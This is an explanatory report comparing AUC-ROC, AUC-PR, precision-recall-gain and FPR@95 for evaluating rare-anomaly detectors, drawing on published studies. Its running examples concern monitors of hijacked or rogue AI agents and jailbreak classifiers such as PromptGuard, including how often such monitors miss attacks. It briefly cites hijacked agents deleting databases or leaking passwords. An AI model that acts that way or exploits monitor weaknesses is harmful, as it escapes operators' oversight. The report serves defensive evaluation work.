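If one detector's ROC curve is never below another's, its precision-recall curve on the same test set is never below the other's either, and vice versa. Davis and Goadrich proved this by comparing the detectors at equal recall, where both catch the same number of anomalies, so the one with the lower FPR has fewer false alarms and higher precision. AUC-ROC and AUC-PR can therefore rank two detectors differently only if their curves cross.

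When two detectors' curves cross, AUC-ROC and AUC-PR can disagree sharply about which detector is better. Davis and Goadrich constructed two detectors for a set of 20 anomalies and 2,000 negatives. The first has an AUC-ROC of 0.813 and an AUC-PR of 0.514, and the second has 0.875 and 0.038. Cook and Ramadas (2020) rebuilt the example in *When to consult precision-recall curves* and looked at where the anomalies fall in each ranking. The first detector ranks half of the anomalies above every negative but scatters the rest far down the list. The second puts every anomaly in roughly the top 500 cases, but few near the top. The first is therefore better for someone who can read only 100 cases, and the second for someone who must find all 20 anomalies.

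The intrusion detector that Axelsson required has a lower AUC-ROC than the running example, but in his installation its AUC-PR would be 0.41, compared with 0.23 for the running example. AUC-PR therefore ranks the two detectors as Axelsson would have wanted.

Ozenne, Subtil and Maucort-Boulch (2015) argue for AUC-PR in *The precision-recall curve overcame the optimism of the receiver operating characteristic curve*. They simulated biomarkers (measurements such as the level of a protein in the blood) in groups of healthy and diseased people, varying the average difference between the groups and the spread within them. When half the people were ill, AUC-ROC and AUC-PR both correlated above 0.95 with the biomarker's precision. At a prevalence of 1%, the correlation was 0.995 for AUC-PR but fell to 0.724 for AUC-ROC, and biomarkers with an AUC-ROC above 0.9 had precision and AUC-PR below 0.2.

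Ozenne and colleagues conclude that AUC-PR is the better summary for rare diseases. This is right for a reader who wants to know what share of positive results will be true. But AUC-PR is an average of precisions, so it is almost bound to correlate closely with precision. A clinic can't use the simulation to decide whether precision matters more to it than missed cases do.

Cook and Ramadas compared two real predictors of corporate fraud, Beneish's M score and Dechow's F score. Each comes from a statistical model that relates features of a company's accounts to enforcement action by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The test data cover 23,980 company-years from 2006 to 2011, of which 103 (0.4%) led to enforcement.

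| Predictor | AUC-ROC | AUC-PR |
|---|---|---|
| M score | 0.578 | 0.0052 |
| F score | 0.565 | 0.0061 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.0043 |

The M score has the higher AUC-ROC, but the F score has the higher AUC-PR. The M score has higher precision only at recalls between 40% and 80%. The F score does better at any cutoff up to the 5,000 highest-scoring companies. An investigator with time to check a few hundred companies would therefore choose the F score.

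The example shows that the two measures can rank predictors differently, but the data barely distinguish these predictors. With 103 frauds, each AUC-ROC has a standard error of about 0.03, more than twice the difference between them. AUC-ROC and AUC-PR also favour the same predictor in every year, the F score from 2006 to 2008 and the M score from 2009 to 2011, and disagree only when the years are pooled. Both predictors are close to random. Cook and Ramadas got better results by averaging the two scores, with an AUC-ROC of 0.587 and an AUC-PR of 0.0065.

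They also describe a case where AUC-ROC changes with prevalence. In their simulation, the positives are the cases whose underlying severity is above a cut-off. When a detector's scores have a correlation of 0.2 with severity, AUC-ROC is 0.59 if half the cases are positive and 0.66 if only 0.5% are. They call this inflation, but AUC-ROC rises because the higher cut-off leaves only the most severe cases as positives, and those are easier to recognise. An operator who narrows the definition of harm from any unauthorised action to serious damage could see the same rise even if the detector had not improved.

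### Few anomalies make the estimate noisy

Precision near the top of the ranking depends on a few cases. The precision-recall curve starts at 100% precision if the highest-scoring case is an anomaly and at zero if it is not. As with AUC-ROC, the number of anomalies in the test set limits how well an evaluator can estimate the area under the curve.

Boyd and colleagues tested four ways of calculating a 95% confidence interval for AUC-PR. On small test sets, the intervals from two popular methods, the bootstrap and ten-fold cross-validation, contained the true value less than 95% of the time. The bootstrap recalculates AUC-PR on many random resamples of the test set, while cross-validation calculates it on ten separate parts of the data. In a few simulations, the cross-validation intervals contained the true value less than 75% of the time. Both methods use less data than the full set for each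 estimate, which makes the estimates more biased, so the intervals are often centred on the wrong value.

Two simple formulas did reach 95%. The shorter one treats the estimated area A as a proportion measured on n cases, where n is the number of anomalies:

A ± 1.96 × √(A(1 − A) / n)

The other method applies the same idea on a logarithmic scale, which keeps the interval between 0 and 1. For an AUC-PR of 0.64 measured on 20 anomalies, it gives a range from 0.42 to 0.82. With 100 anomalies, the range is 0.54 to 0.73. Narrowing it to about 0.03 on either side takes roughly 1,000 anomalies, which is more than most collections of hijacked or misbehaving agent sessions contain.

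Beam compared how well AUC-ROC and AUC-PR tell similar detectors apart. The two metrics have different scales, so Beam converted the uncertainty in AUC-PR into the equivalent uncertainty in AUC-ROC. In simulations with 10,000 cases and normally distributed scores, AUC-PR was typically about 10% less precise than AUC-ROC, and about 30% less precise for weak detectors of rare anomalies. AUC-PR was more precise only when the detector had an AUC-ROC of 0.95, the highest in the simulation, and anomalies made up 20% or less of cases. On real records of 69,973 hospital patients with diabetes, 9% of whom were readmitted within 30 days, the 95% interval for a weak predictor of readmission was 0.014 wide by AUC-ROC and 0.025 wide by AUC-PR.

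Under these assumptions, a group that wants the highest AUC-PR should often compare its early designs by AUC-ROC and report AUC-PR for the best one. This advice depends especially on the assumption that an improvement raises the scores of all anomalies by the same amount. AUC-ROC would be a poor guide if the group's changes mostly affected the few negatives at the top of the ranking.

### Comparing values from different test sets

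Differences in prevalence make AUC-PR values from different test sets hard to compare. Part of the difficulty is that some of the precision-recall plot is out of reach, as a second group led by Boyd pointed out. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, start from the fact that false alarms can't outnumber the negatives. With 100 anomalies and 200 negatives, a recall of 60% and a precision of 20% would require 240 false alarms, which is impossible. In general,

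precision ≥ πR / (1 − π + πR)

The area below this boundary is the lowest AUC-PR that any detector can have, even one that ranks every negative above every anomaly:

minimum AUC-PR = 1 + (1 − π) ln(1 − π) / π

The minimum AUC-PR is about 0.005 at a prevalence of 1%, 0.05 at 10% and 0.31 at 50%. Discarding negatives until a test set with 1% anomalies is balanced therefore raises the lowest possible score by about 0.3 without any change to the detector. The minimum is negligible when anomalies are rare, so it matters mainly for test sets with a much higher proportion of anomalies than real traffic.

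The problem becomes worse when researchers average AUC-PR over several tasks. Boyd and colleagues examined a benchmark on a film database in which one task is to predict people's gender (prevalence near 50%) and another is to predict the genre associated with a person (prevalence near 5%). An AUC-PR of 0.4 is worse than random on the first task and reasonably good on the second, yet the average weights both scores equally.

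They propose subtracting the minimum and rescaling, so that the worst possible ranking scores 0 and the best scores 1. For one published system, this lowers the average AUC-PR over six tasks from 0.73 to 0.68, and the score on the gender task, which was already close to chance, from 0.509 to 0.325. But the rescaled measure still depends on prevalence. A random detector would score 0.28 at 50% prevalence and about 0.005 at 1%.

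### Recomputing the area for a stated prevalence

A more direct repair is to choose a reference prevalence π₀ and calculate what precision would be if anomalies made up that share of cases. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, developed this method at Worldline, a payments company where the share of fraudulent transactions can change tenfold from one day to the next. They multiply the count of false alarms by a weight:

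precision at π₀ = hits / (hits + w × false alarms), where w = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

This is the identity relating precision, recall and FPR, with π₀ in place of the test set's prevalence. Averaging the result over the anomalies gives prevalence-weighted average precision. In the list of ten cases, a reference prevalence of 1 in 11 gives w = 10. Average precision then falls from 0.79 to 0.50, as it did when the test set held ten copies of each negative.

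Siblini and colleagues checked the formula on a public set of credit-card transactions in which 0.17% are fraudulent. They compared it with an older method, which randomly removes cases until the set has the desired prevalence, repeats this many times and averages the results. The two methods gave very close values, but the formula needs only one calculation. A company can also compare the weighted figure with the ordinary one to find out why AUC-PR has fallen. If only the ordinary figure drops, fraud has become rarer, but if both drop, the detector has become worse at recognising fraud.

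The choice of π₀ can change which detector ranks higher. At a π₀ of 1%, the running example's detector has an AUC-PR of 0.85 and the one Axelsson asked for has 0.71. At 0.1%, the order reverses, with 0.64 for the first and 0.69 for the second. Siblini and colleagues found similar sensitivity in real models. On four data sets with a prevalence below 1%, setting π₀ to an arbitrary 50% produced rankings closer to those of AUC-ROC than to those of ordinary AUC-PR. They therefore advise setting π₀ to a realistic value, such as the historical average, or to the lowest prevalence expected in use to prepare for the worst case.

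Reweighting can't supply information that the test set lacks. On a balanced set reweighted to a prevalence of 0.1%, each false alarm counts 999 times, so one unusual negative with a high score can greatly distort the estimate. If a set of 1,000 negatives produces no false alarms at some threshold, the weighted precision is 100%, although the true FPR could easily be as high as 0.3%. At 0.1% prevalence, that FPR would limit precision to 25%.

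### Precision-recall-gain curves

Flach and Kull, in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves* (2015), object to taking the ordinary average of precision values. A precision of 100% means one alarm per hit, and a precision of 1% means 100 alarms per hit. The ordinary average of the two precisions is about 50%, or two alarms per hit, but the average workload is 50.5 alarms per hit, which corresponds to a precision of about 2%. This 2% is the harmonic mean of the two precisions. The F₁ score already uses the harmonic mean to combine precision and recall at one threshold, and Flach and Kull argue that the area under the precision-recall curve should follow the same scale.

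They replace precision and recall with two "gains":

precision gain = (precision − π) / ((1 − π) × precision)

recall gain = (recall − π) / ((1 − π) × recall)

Precision gain is 0 when precision equals the prevalence of anomalies and 1 when precision is 100%, and recall gain is scaled the same way. A detector that flags everything has a precision gain of 0 and a recall gain of 1 at any prevalence. Points on the new plot can correctly be joined with straight lines, and the area under the curve is directly related to an average F₁ score on the harmonic scale.

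The change often affects which model looks best. Flach and Kull ranked 30 models on each of 886 classification tasks. The model with the largest area under the gain curve differed from the one with the highest AUC-PR in 24% of the tasks, while AUC-PR and AUC-ROC gave different best models in 29%. On one data set, AdaBoost (a method that combines many simple classifiers) had a lower AUC-PR than logistic regression, 0.724 against 0.773, but a larger area under the gain curve, 0.714 against 0.687. AdaBoost did badly among its highest-scoring cases, which the gain curve leaves out because recall there is still below the prevalence.

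The gain scale has a serious drawback for rare anomalies. Siblini and colleagues observe that nearly all values are close to 1 when prevalence is close to zero, which makes the area hardly usable. Substituting the definition of precision shows why, since precision gain reduces to 1 − FPR / recall and prevalence cancels out. When the running example's recall drops from 90% to 50%, its precision rises from 8.3% to 77%, but its precision gain rises only from 0.989 to 0.9997. Like AUC-ROC, precision gain therefore does not show the burden of false alarms.

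## Whether rarity alone is a reason to prefer AUC-PR

Many researchers report AUC-PR simply because anomalies are rare, whatever the detector is for. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on classifying imbalanced data, warns that AUC-ROC can mislead because the abundant normal cases may dominate its value. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to choosing metrics, gives the different reason that a low FPR can still mean many false alarms.

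McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that the general rule of preferring AUC-PR when anomalies are rare is wrong. To see how the rule spread, they searched more than 1.5 million papers with keywords and language models, then checked the results by hand. They found 424 papers that made the claim. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only works that do not make it. The claim was most often misattributed to Davis and Goadrich, who wrote that ROC curves can look too optimistic when anomalies are rare, but not that AUC-PR should replace AUC-ROC. These citation problems don't show that the claim is false, so the case against it depends on the mathematics.

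McDermott and colleagues also reject the argument that AUC-PR is less misleading because its values are lower. Raising AUC-ROC to a high power would lower its values too, without changing how detectors rank. In the running example, raising the AUC-ROC of 0.995 to the hundredth power gives 0.61, close to the AUC-PR of 0.64. A metric's usefulness for choosing between detectors depends on which improvements raise it and by how much.

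### Two averages over the anomalies

Suppose a test set has ten cases, two of them anomalies. Detector A ranks the anomalies 1st and 6th, and detector B ranks them 3rd and 4th. The first theorem in the paper by McDermott and colleagues expresses both areas as averages over the anomalies. For each anomaly, we set the threshold t at its score and note the FPR. Then

AUC-ROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

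AUC-PR = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / alarm share(t)]

The alarm share is the fraction of all cases, anomalies and negatives together, that raise an alarm at t. For the two detectors, the calculation is:

| Detector | Anomaly's rank | FPR | Alarm share | FPR / alarm share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0% | 10% | 0 |
| A | 6 | 50% | 60% | 0.83 |
| B | 3 | 25% | 30% | 0.83 |
| B | 4 | 25% | 40% | 0.63 |

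The FPR averages 25% for both detectors, so both have an AUC-ROC of 0.75. The last column averages 0.42 for A and 0.73 for B. Multiplying these averages by 0.8, the share of negatives, and subtracting the results from 1 gives an AUC-PR of 0.67 for A and 0.42 for B.

The second formula is average precision in another form. By Bayes' theorem, (1 − π) × FPR / alarm share is the fraction of alarms that are false, and subtracting it from 1 gives precision.

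Both formulas give every anomaly the same weight, so the abundant negatives do not outweigh the anomalies in AUC-ROC, although *VAE-Inf* suggests they might. For a given test set, the two areas differ only because AUC-PR divides each FPR by the alarm share, the fraction of all cases flagged at that threshold. A false alarm therefore lowers AUC-PR more when few other cases score as high as it does.

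### Which ranking errors each area rewards

The smallest improvement to a ranking is to swap an anomaly with a negative directly above it. As in the earlier list of ten cases, each swap raises AUC-ROC by the same amount, 1 / (anomalies × negatives), wherever it happens in the ranking. AUC-PR rises more when the swapped pair has higher scores, according to the paper's second theorem.

We can calculate the gain in AUC-PR directly. Suppose the anomaly is at rank r and is the kth anomaly from the top. The swap moves it to rank r − 1, so precision at its threshold rises from k/r to k/(r − 1). Precision at the other anomalies' thresholds does not change. With n anomalies,

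gain in AUC-PR = k / (n × r × (r − 1))

In the running example, the 50th anomaly is at about rank 65 and the 90th is at about rank 1,089. Moving the 50th up one rank, past a negative, raises AUC-PR about 160 times as much as doing the same for the 90th.

McDermott and colleagues state the theorem as a strict rule, but it has exceptions. Consider a ranking with four negatives at the top, then four anomalies, a negative and a last anomaly. Its average precision is 0.392. Swapping ranks 4 and 5 to correct the upper error raises it to 0.4024, but swapping ranks 9 and 10 to correct the lower one raises it more, to 0.4035, contrary to the theorem. The proof is wrong because it subtracts the removed false alarm from the number of false alarms but not from the total number of alarms.

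Such exceptions occur when many negatives rank near the top. Suppose again that 100 harmless backup sessions outscore every anomaly in the operator's traffic. Moving the top anomaly past one backup session would raise AUC-PR only about 5% as much as moving an anomaly in the middle of the range past one ordinary negative.

McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUC-ROC and AUC-PR depends on how people will use the detector, not on class imbalance. But rarity affects how much the choice matters. If the running example had 50,000 anomalies and 50,000 negatives, a swap at 50% recall would raise AUC-PR less than twice as much as a swap at 90% recall, instead of 160 times as much. Most alarms on the balanced set are hits at both recall levels, so raising recall from 50% to 90% increases the number of alarms only from about 25,000 to 45,500. In the operator's traffic, the same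 change increases it from 65 to 1,089, mostly through false alarms.

The same effect may explain a result in *Evaluating link prediction* (2025), which compares methods for predicting connections in networks. The AUC-PR and AUC-ROC rankings of these methods agreed poorly on several imbalanced test sets, so the paper recommends AUC-PR or precision at a cut-off. But the disagreement shows only that the choice of metric matters, not which ranking suits the task.

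### Groups with different rates of anomalies

The third theorem concerns test sets that combine groups with different prevalences. It assumes that the detector's scores are calibrated in the low-prevalence group, so that, for example, 30% of the cases with a score of 0.3 are anomalies. The share of a calibrated group that scores above τ can't exceed the group's prevalence divided by τ. If 1% of the group are anomalies, at most 2% can score above 0.5. Most of the highest-scoring errors will then involve the group with more anomalies, and correcting those errors usually raises AUC-PR the most.

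According to the theorem, as prevalence in one group approaches zero, the swap that raises AUC-PR the most will almost certainly be between two members of the other group. But this doesn't distinguish AUC-PR from AUC-ROC. In a data set of fixed size, the first group will eventually contain no anomalies, and its scores will all approach zero. Nearly every remaining error will then be within the other group, so the best swap for AUC-ROC will be in that group too.

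The simulations are more informative because they compare the two metrics at realistic prevalences. McDermott and colleagues created two groups of 200 cases, with prevalences of 5% and 1%, and a detector with an AUC-ROC of about 0.85. They then corrected 50 errors, one at a time. To improve AUC-ROC, they chose errors at random, since correcting any error raises it by the same amount. To improve AUC-PR, they always corrected the highest-scoring error. Over 20 simulated data sets, random correction improved both groups about equally, while correcting the highest-scoring errors mostly improved the high-prevalence group.

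In another version, with 100 cases in each group, they repeatedly tried a few random shuffles that moved cases by up to three places, and kept the best one. When they chose the best by AUC-PR, the low-prevalence group's AUC-ROC fell. This shows that selecting by AUC-PR can harm that group, but the groups are very small. At a prevalence of 1%, the low-prevalence group has about two anomalies in the first version and one in the second, so its AUC-ROC depends on where one or two cases fall.

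The researchers also tested the idea on four real data sets, on incomes, repeat offences, bar exam results and deaths in intensive care. They trained many models on each and compared results by sex and by race. They asked whether models with a high overall AUC-PR tended to favour the group with the higher prevalence of positives, and whether they did so more than models with a high overall AUC-ROC. The results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences. Where prevalences differed more, AUC-PR was more closely associated with an advantage for the high-prevalence group. Across the eight comparisons, the rank correlation between the ratio of prevalences and the size of this effect was 0.905.

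None of these data sets involves rare events. The lowest prevalence in any group is 9%, the largest ratio between groups is less than three, and most people in the bar exam data passed, which counts as a positive. The experiment therefore supports the predicted direction of the effect but gives little evidence of its size when anomalies are rare.

An operator of AI agents could face a similar problem if attackers hijack 5% of web-browsing sessions but only 1% of coding sessions. Choosing detectors by AUC-PR might favour those that improve mainly on browsing. This would be unfair if the operator had promised all its customers equal protection, but the emphasis on browsing could be useful if it just wanted to find as many attacks as possible per hour of review.

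### What happens when negatives are added

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, studied this question with simulations and a case study from biology. They simulated three detectors. For each, the scores of anomalies and negatives followed normal curves of equal width, with the anomalies centred 0.5, 1 or 1.5 standard deviations above the negatives. Each test set had 10,000 cases, of which 1%, 10% or 50% were anomalies. Over 1,000 repetitions, each detector's typical AUC-ROC and the order of the detectors stayed the same at all three percentages, while each detector's AUC-PR changed greatly.

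This follows from the definitions, as it did when each negative in the earlier ten-case list had ten copies. The simulation counters the common worry that AUC-ROC loses information about anomalies when they become rare. A single estimate does become less reliable, though, because it is based on fewer anomalies.

The case study concerns paratopes, the parts of an antibody that bind to its target. A program called Paragraph predicts which positions on an antibody belong to the paratope. In the test data, between a quarter and a third of positions do. Richardson and colleagues changed this share in two ways:

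- They drew more or fewer negatives at random from the existing ones. AUC-ROC stayed the same, but AUC-PR changed.
- They added copies of the lowest-scoring negative. AUC-ROC rose, but AUC-PR stayed the same.

Suppose the evaluator adds 90 easy negatives to the test set for detectors A and B, all scoring below the ten original cases. Prevalence falls from 20% to 2%. Each detector still has four wrongly ordered pairs, but now out of 196 instead of 16, so both AUC-ROC values rise from 0.75 to 0.98. AUC-PR remains 0.67 for A and 0.42 for B, because no new negative outscores an anomaly. Making anomalies rarer can therefore change either AUC-ROC or AUC-PR, depending on which negatives the evaluator adds.

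Richardson and colleagues consider AUC-ROC better for comparing results across data sets with different prevalences. They tried to correct AUC-PR by subtracting its chance level, dividing by it, or rescaling between chance and 1, but all three results still depended on prevalence. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) studies detectors that read a language model's internal activity to find incorrect tool calls. To compare results across models, it divides AUC-PR by its chance level, which is each model's error rate. As the running example showed, this ratio can rise as anomalies become rarer, so a detector may look better on models that make fewer errors. The paper also reports AUC-ROC, which avoids this problem.

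The antibody study also compares Paragraph with a simple baseline based only on how often each position belongs to a paratope. Paragraph has an AUC-ROC of 0.89 and an AUC-PR of 0.74, compared with 0.87 and 0.65 for the baseline. The small difference in AUC-ROC isn't due to rarity, because Richardson and colleagues got the same AUC-ROC when they resampled the negatives to balance the data. Paragraph's advantage is mostly among the highest-scoring positions. When the researchers considered only FPRs up to 10%, its lead in rescaled partial AUC was 0.07.

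### When misses are costly

Missing a rare anomaly can do a lot of harm or very little, and so can a false alarm. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) warn against confusing class imbalance with how serious errors are. They reviewed 32 performance measures and found no grounds for calling AUC-ROC misleading when the condition is rare.

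Van Calster and colleagues' main example is a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Experts often recommend advanced surgery if the risk is at least 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. This ratio reflects the harm of each kind of error, not how common malignant tumours are. They criticise AUC-PR for mixing a detector's ability to separate cases with an unstated judgment about the harm of errors. They also say that no value of AUC-ROC is enough to show that a model is useful, whether the condition is rare or common. They recommend reporting AUC-ROC together with a measure that accounts for the harm of errors.

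McDermott and colleagues recommend AUC-ROC when nobody knows how the detector will be used, when misses are especially harmful, or when different groups should benefit equally. They recommend AUC-PR when false alarms are much worse than misses and fairness between groups is not a concern, such as when choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests.

Their advice for problems where misses do serious harm is only partly right. They argue that the threshold in cancer screening will be low, so correcting errors among high-scoring cases won't change which cancers the screening misses. The important errors involve low-scoring anomalies, and AUC-PR usually gives those the least weight. For example, catching both anomalies requires an FPR of 50% with detector A and 25% with detector B, so B is better for someone who must catch every anomaly, but AUC-PR ranks A well above B.

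AUC-ROC doesn't make this mistake, but it can't identify B as the better detector either, because both score 0.75. B ranks the harder anomaly two places higher than A does and the easier one two places lower, and AUC-ROC gives these changes equal weight. When missing an anomaly has serious consequences, a more suitable metric would give more weight to the harder anomaly. McDermott and colleagues themselves say that the metric should favour corrections at lower scores in this situation.

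A small change in ranking would give the wrong detector for this purpose a higher AUC-ROC. If A ranked its second anomaly 5th instead of 6th, its AUC-ROC would be 0.81, compared with 0.75 for B. But catching both anomalies would still require a higher FPR with A (37.5%) than with B (25%).

AUC-ROC can still be a better guide than AUC-PR when anomalies are rare. In Davis and Goadrich's example with 20 anomalies, AUC-ROC favours the detector that finds all of them sooner, while AUC-PR favours the other. But an operator who knows what share of anomalies the detector must catch can compare false-positive rates at that recall instead of using either AUC.

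### When reviewers start at the top

The argument for AUC-PR is strongest when people review alarms from the highest score down and run out of time before the end. Beam gives the example of a health system that can help only its sickest patients. The order of cases far down the list doesn't affect who gets help, so a metric that emphasises the top is appropriate.

When anomalies are rare, finding them usually means searching far more cases than people can read. AUC-PR is therefore often a sensible choice for rare anomalies, but the reason is the shortage of reviewers. Some rare-event detectors don't have that problem, such as the one in Claude Code's auto mode, where software handles the alarms.

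AUC-ROC fits a small review team badly. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which studies scores for finding wrong answers from language models, shows how AUC-ROC relates to the share of cases that a team can review:

average recall over all review budgets = π/2 + (1 − π) × AUC-ROC

The average gives equal weight to every budget, from reviewing nothing to reviewing everything. For both A and B it is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.70. Half the weight falls on budgets that cover more than half of all cases, and few operators of large systems could review that many. The paper reports AUC-ROC so that others can compare results, but bases its claims about practical use on fixed budgets.

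At particular budgets, the two detectors perform differently:

| Cases reviewed | Anomalies found with A | Anomalies found with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 or more | 2 | 2 |

A has the higher AUC-PR, and it is the right choice for a reviewer who can read one or two cases. A reviewer who can read four or five would find more anomalies with B. AUC-PR emphasises the top of the ranking but doesn't account for where a particular team will stop reading. In the running example, a team that can open 1,089 sessions needs to know how many anomalies are among them, and AUC-PR doesn't show that.

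Richardson and colleagues prefer partial AUC for these situations. They imagine a scientist who has 100,000 antibody sequences and can afford to test only 100. They suggest calculating the area up to an FPR of 10%, a common limit in their field. But if nearly all the sequences are negatives, this limit allows about 10,000 false alarms, 100 times the scientist's budget. A limit of 0.1% would allow about 100, which fits the budget much better.

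Some operators must limit the share of their alarms that are false, rather than the number they review. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both AUC-ROC and AUC-PR for this purpose. Even AUC-PR is unsuitable, because it averages precision over different recalls without requiring precision to stay above any limit. The paper instead measures the highest recall a detector can reach while keeping this share within a given limit.

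## False-positive rate at a required recall

The false-positive rate at a required recall is the share of negatives that raise an alarm when the threshold is just low enough to catch a chosen share of the anomalies. Researchers write it FPR@95 when that share is 95%. To calculate it, an evaluator:

1. chooses the required recall
2. scores a set of anomalies that the detector did not see in training, and finds the highest threshold that catches at least the required share of them
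3. counts the negatives that score at or above this threshold, and divides by the total number of negatives

With 100 anomalies and a required recall of 95%, the threshold is the 95th-highest score among the anomalies. A perfect detector has an FPR@95 of 0, and one that scores cases at random has about 95%.

Detectors with few distinct scores often overshoot the required recall. Suppose a monitor that rates suspicion from 1 to 10 catches 93% of anomalies at a threshold of 7 and 98% at 6. An evaluator who requires 95% has to use 6 and should report the actual recall of 98%.

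The metric suits safety monitoring because a miss can do far more harm than a false alarm. A hijacked agent may delete a database or send out a password before anyone can stop it, while a false alarm usually takes a reviewer a few minutes to check. The operator can first decide what share of attacks it will tolerate missing, then measure how many false alarms result. AUC-ROC and AUC-PR don't separate missed attacks from false alarms in this way, because both average over thresholds that miss many of the anomalies, and good results there can make up for bad ones at high recall. In the earlier ten-case example, only FPR at full recall favoured detector B, which finds both anomalies sooner.

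### The price of a higher recall

In the running example, the price rises steeply as the required recall approaches 100%:

| Required recall | FPR | Anomalies missed | False alarms | False alarms per extra anomaly caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 10 | about 1,000 | 11 |
| 95% | 2.5% | 5 | about 2,500 | 300 |
| 99% | 10% | 1 | about 10,000 | 1,900 |

The last column compares each row with the one above it, and the first row with a detector that never raises an alarm. At five minutes per review, going from 90% to 95% recall takes about 25 hours of review time for each extra anomaly caught, and going from 95% to 99% takes about 155 hours.

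All of these settings produce far more false alarms than true ones. As noted earlier, an even split at 90% recall needs an FPR of about 0.09%, which allows 90 false alarms to match the 90 true ones. In general, half of the alarms are true when

FPR = πR / (1 − π)

At full recall, this is the ratio of anomalies to negatives. *Benchmark of Data Preprocessing Methods for Imbalanced Classification* (Haluška, Brabec and Komárek, 2023) uses the same ratio as a rule of thumb for the highest FPR that a practically useful classifier can have. For the operator's traffic, the rule gives a maximum FPR of about 0.1%. At that FPR and 90% recall, 47% of alarms would be true.

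For half of the running example's alarms to be real anomalies at 90% recall, its FPR would have to fall by a factor of about eleven, to 0.09%. The mean score of the anomalies would then have to be 4.40 standard deviations above the mean score of the negatives, instead of 3.61. This large improvement would raise AUC-ROC only from 0.995 to 0.999.

*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of rogue agents, compares real detectors. A language model acting as judge catches 95.4% of rogue runs at an FPR of 5.6%. A detector based on fixed patterns catches 86% at an FPR of 78%, which the paper calls "operationally useless". This is fair, since a rogue run is only 1.1 times as likely to be flagged by the pattern detector as a harmless one. On the test set, 8.1% of runs are rogue, a rate the paper describes as realistic, and 60% of the judge's alarms are true. If only 0.1% of an operator's runs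 were rogue, fewer than 2% of the judge's alarms would be true at the same recall and FPR.

### Two metrics with the same name

FPR@95 is a standard metric in out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike a model's training data. For example, if an image classifier was trained only on animals and vehicles, the detector should flag a picture of a house number as an anomaly.

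Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat anomalies as the positive class, so their FPR@95 is the share of normal images that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of the anomalies. They cite several earlier papers, from 2016 onwards, that used the metric, and value it because it makes comparisons among strong detectors clear. In their results for a classifier of house numbers, the improvement is easier to see in FPR@95 than in AUC-ROC. Training the classifier to be less confident on a large, varied collection of outliers raised AUC-ROC from 0.980 to 1.000 and cut FPR@95 from 6.3% to 0.1%, or from one normal image in 16 to one in 1,000.

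Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, used almost the same name for a different quantity a year earlier. They count normal images as positives, so their "true-positive rate" of 95% means that 95% of normal images are classified as normal, and their "false-positive rate" is the share of anomalies that are also classified as normal. Their method, ODIN, lowered this share from 34.7% to 4.3% in one test. In this report's terms, ODIN raised recall from 65.3% to 95.7% at a fixed FPR of 5%.

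The two meanings are easy to confuse. The baseline that ODIN improved on scores each image by the classifier's highest class probability, and Hendrycks and colleagues also report 34.9% for it. Their figure is the share of normal images flagged, while the 34.7% baseline figure is the share of anomalies missed. Because both come from classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a common set of small photographs, a reader could mistake one for a near-exact replication of the other. The network designs and test anomalies also differ.

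For the running example both figures happen to be 2.5%, because its two score curves have equal width. They can otherwise be far apart, and can even rank detectors in opposite orders. The score distributions that Saito and Rehmsmeier chose for their two simulated detectors, which have the same AUC-ROC, imply:

| Detector | Negatives flagged at 95% recall | Anomalies missed at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
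| Poor early retrieval | 53% | 81% |
| Good early retrieval | 81% | 53% |

A paper could report either column as FPR@95, and lower is better in both. The detector with poor early retrieval has the better score in one column and the worse score in the other.

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found papers using each definition and others that don't say which class is positive. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found that papers citing one another switch between the two definitions without explanation. It calls them FPR95-OOD and FPR95-ID, after the class that counts as positive.

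Confusion over which class is positive has continued. The benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) both count normal images as positives. A survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), defines FPR@95 as the share of anomalies mistaken for normal inputs, but then says it shows a model's tendency to raise "false alarms". Under that definition, it shows the tendency to miss anomalies. FPR@95 values from different papers are comparable only if the papers count the same class as positive. AUC-ROC doesn't depend on this choice, because swapping the classes and reversing the scores leaves the same pairs in the right order. AUC-PR does, which is why Liang and colleagues give one value for each choice of positive class.

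### Fixing the false-positive rate instead

Some researchers deliberately fix the FPR and report recall, with anomalies as the positive class throughout. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, do this for a set of security tools that Meta uses in production. One of the tools, PromptGuard, is a small classifier that looks for jailbreaks, which are texts written to make a language model ignore its instructions. It checks user prompts and material that an agent reads, most of which is harmless, so frequent false alarms would make the agent hard to use. The researchers therefore report recall at an FPR of 1%, on a private test set:

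| Model | AUC (English) | Recall at 1% FPR (English) |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% |
| PromptGuard 2, 86 million parameters | 0.98 | 97.5% |
| PromptGuard 2, 22 million parameters | 0.995 | 88.7% |

The old model has a slightly higher AUC than the larger new one. But at the false-positive rate that Meta's researchers consider acceptable, the old model misses nearly 80% of the attacks, while the new one misses 2.5%.

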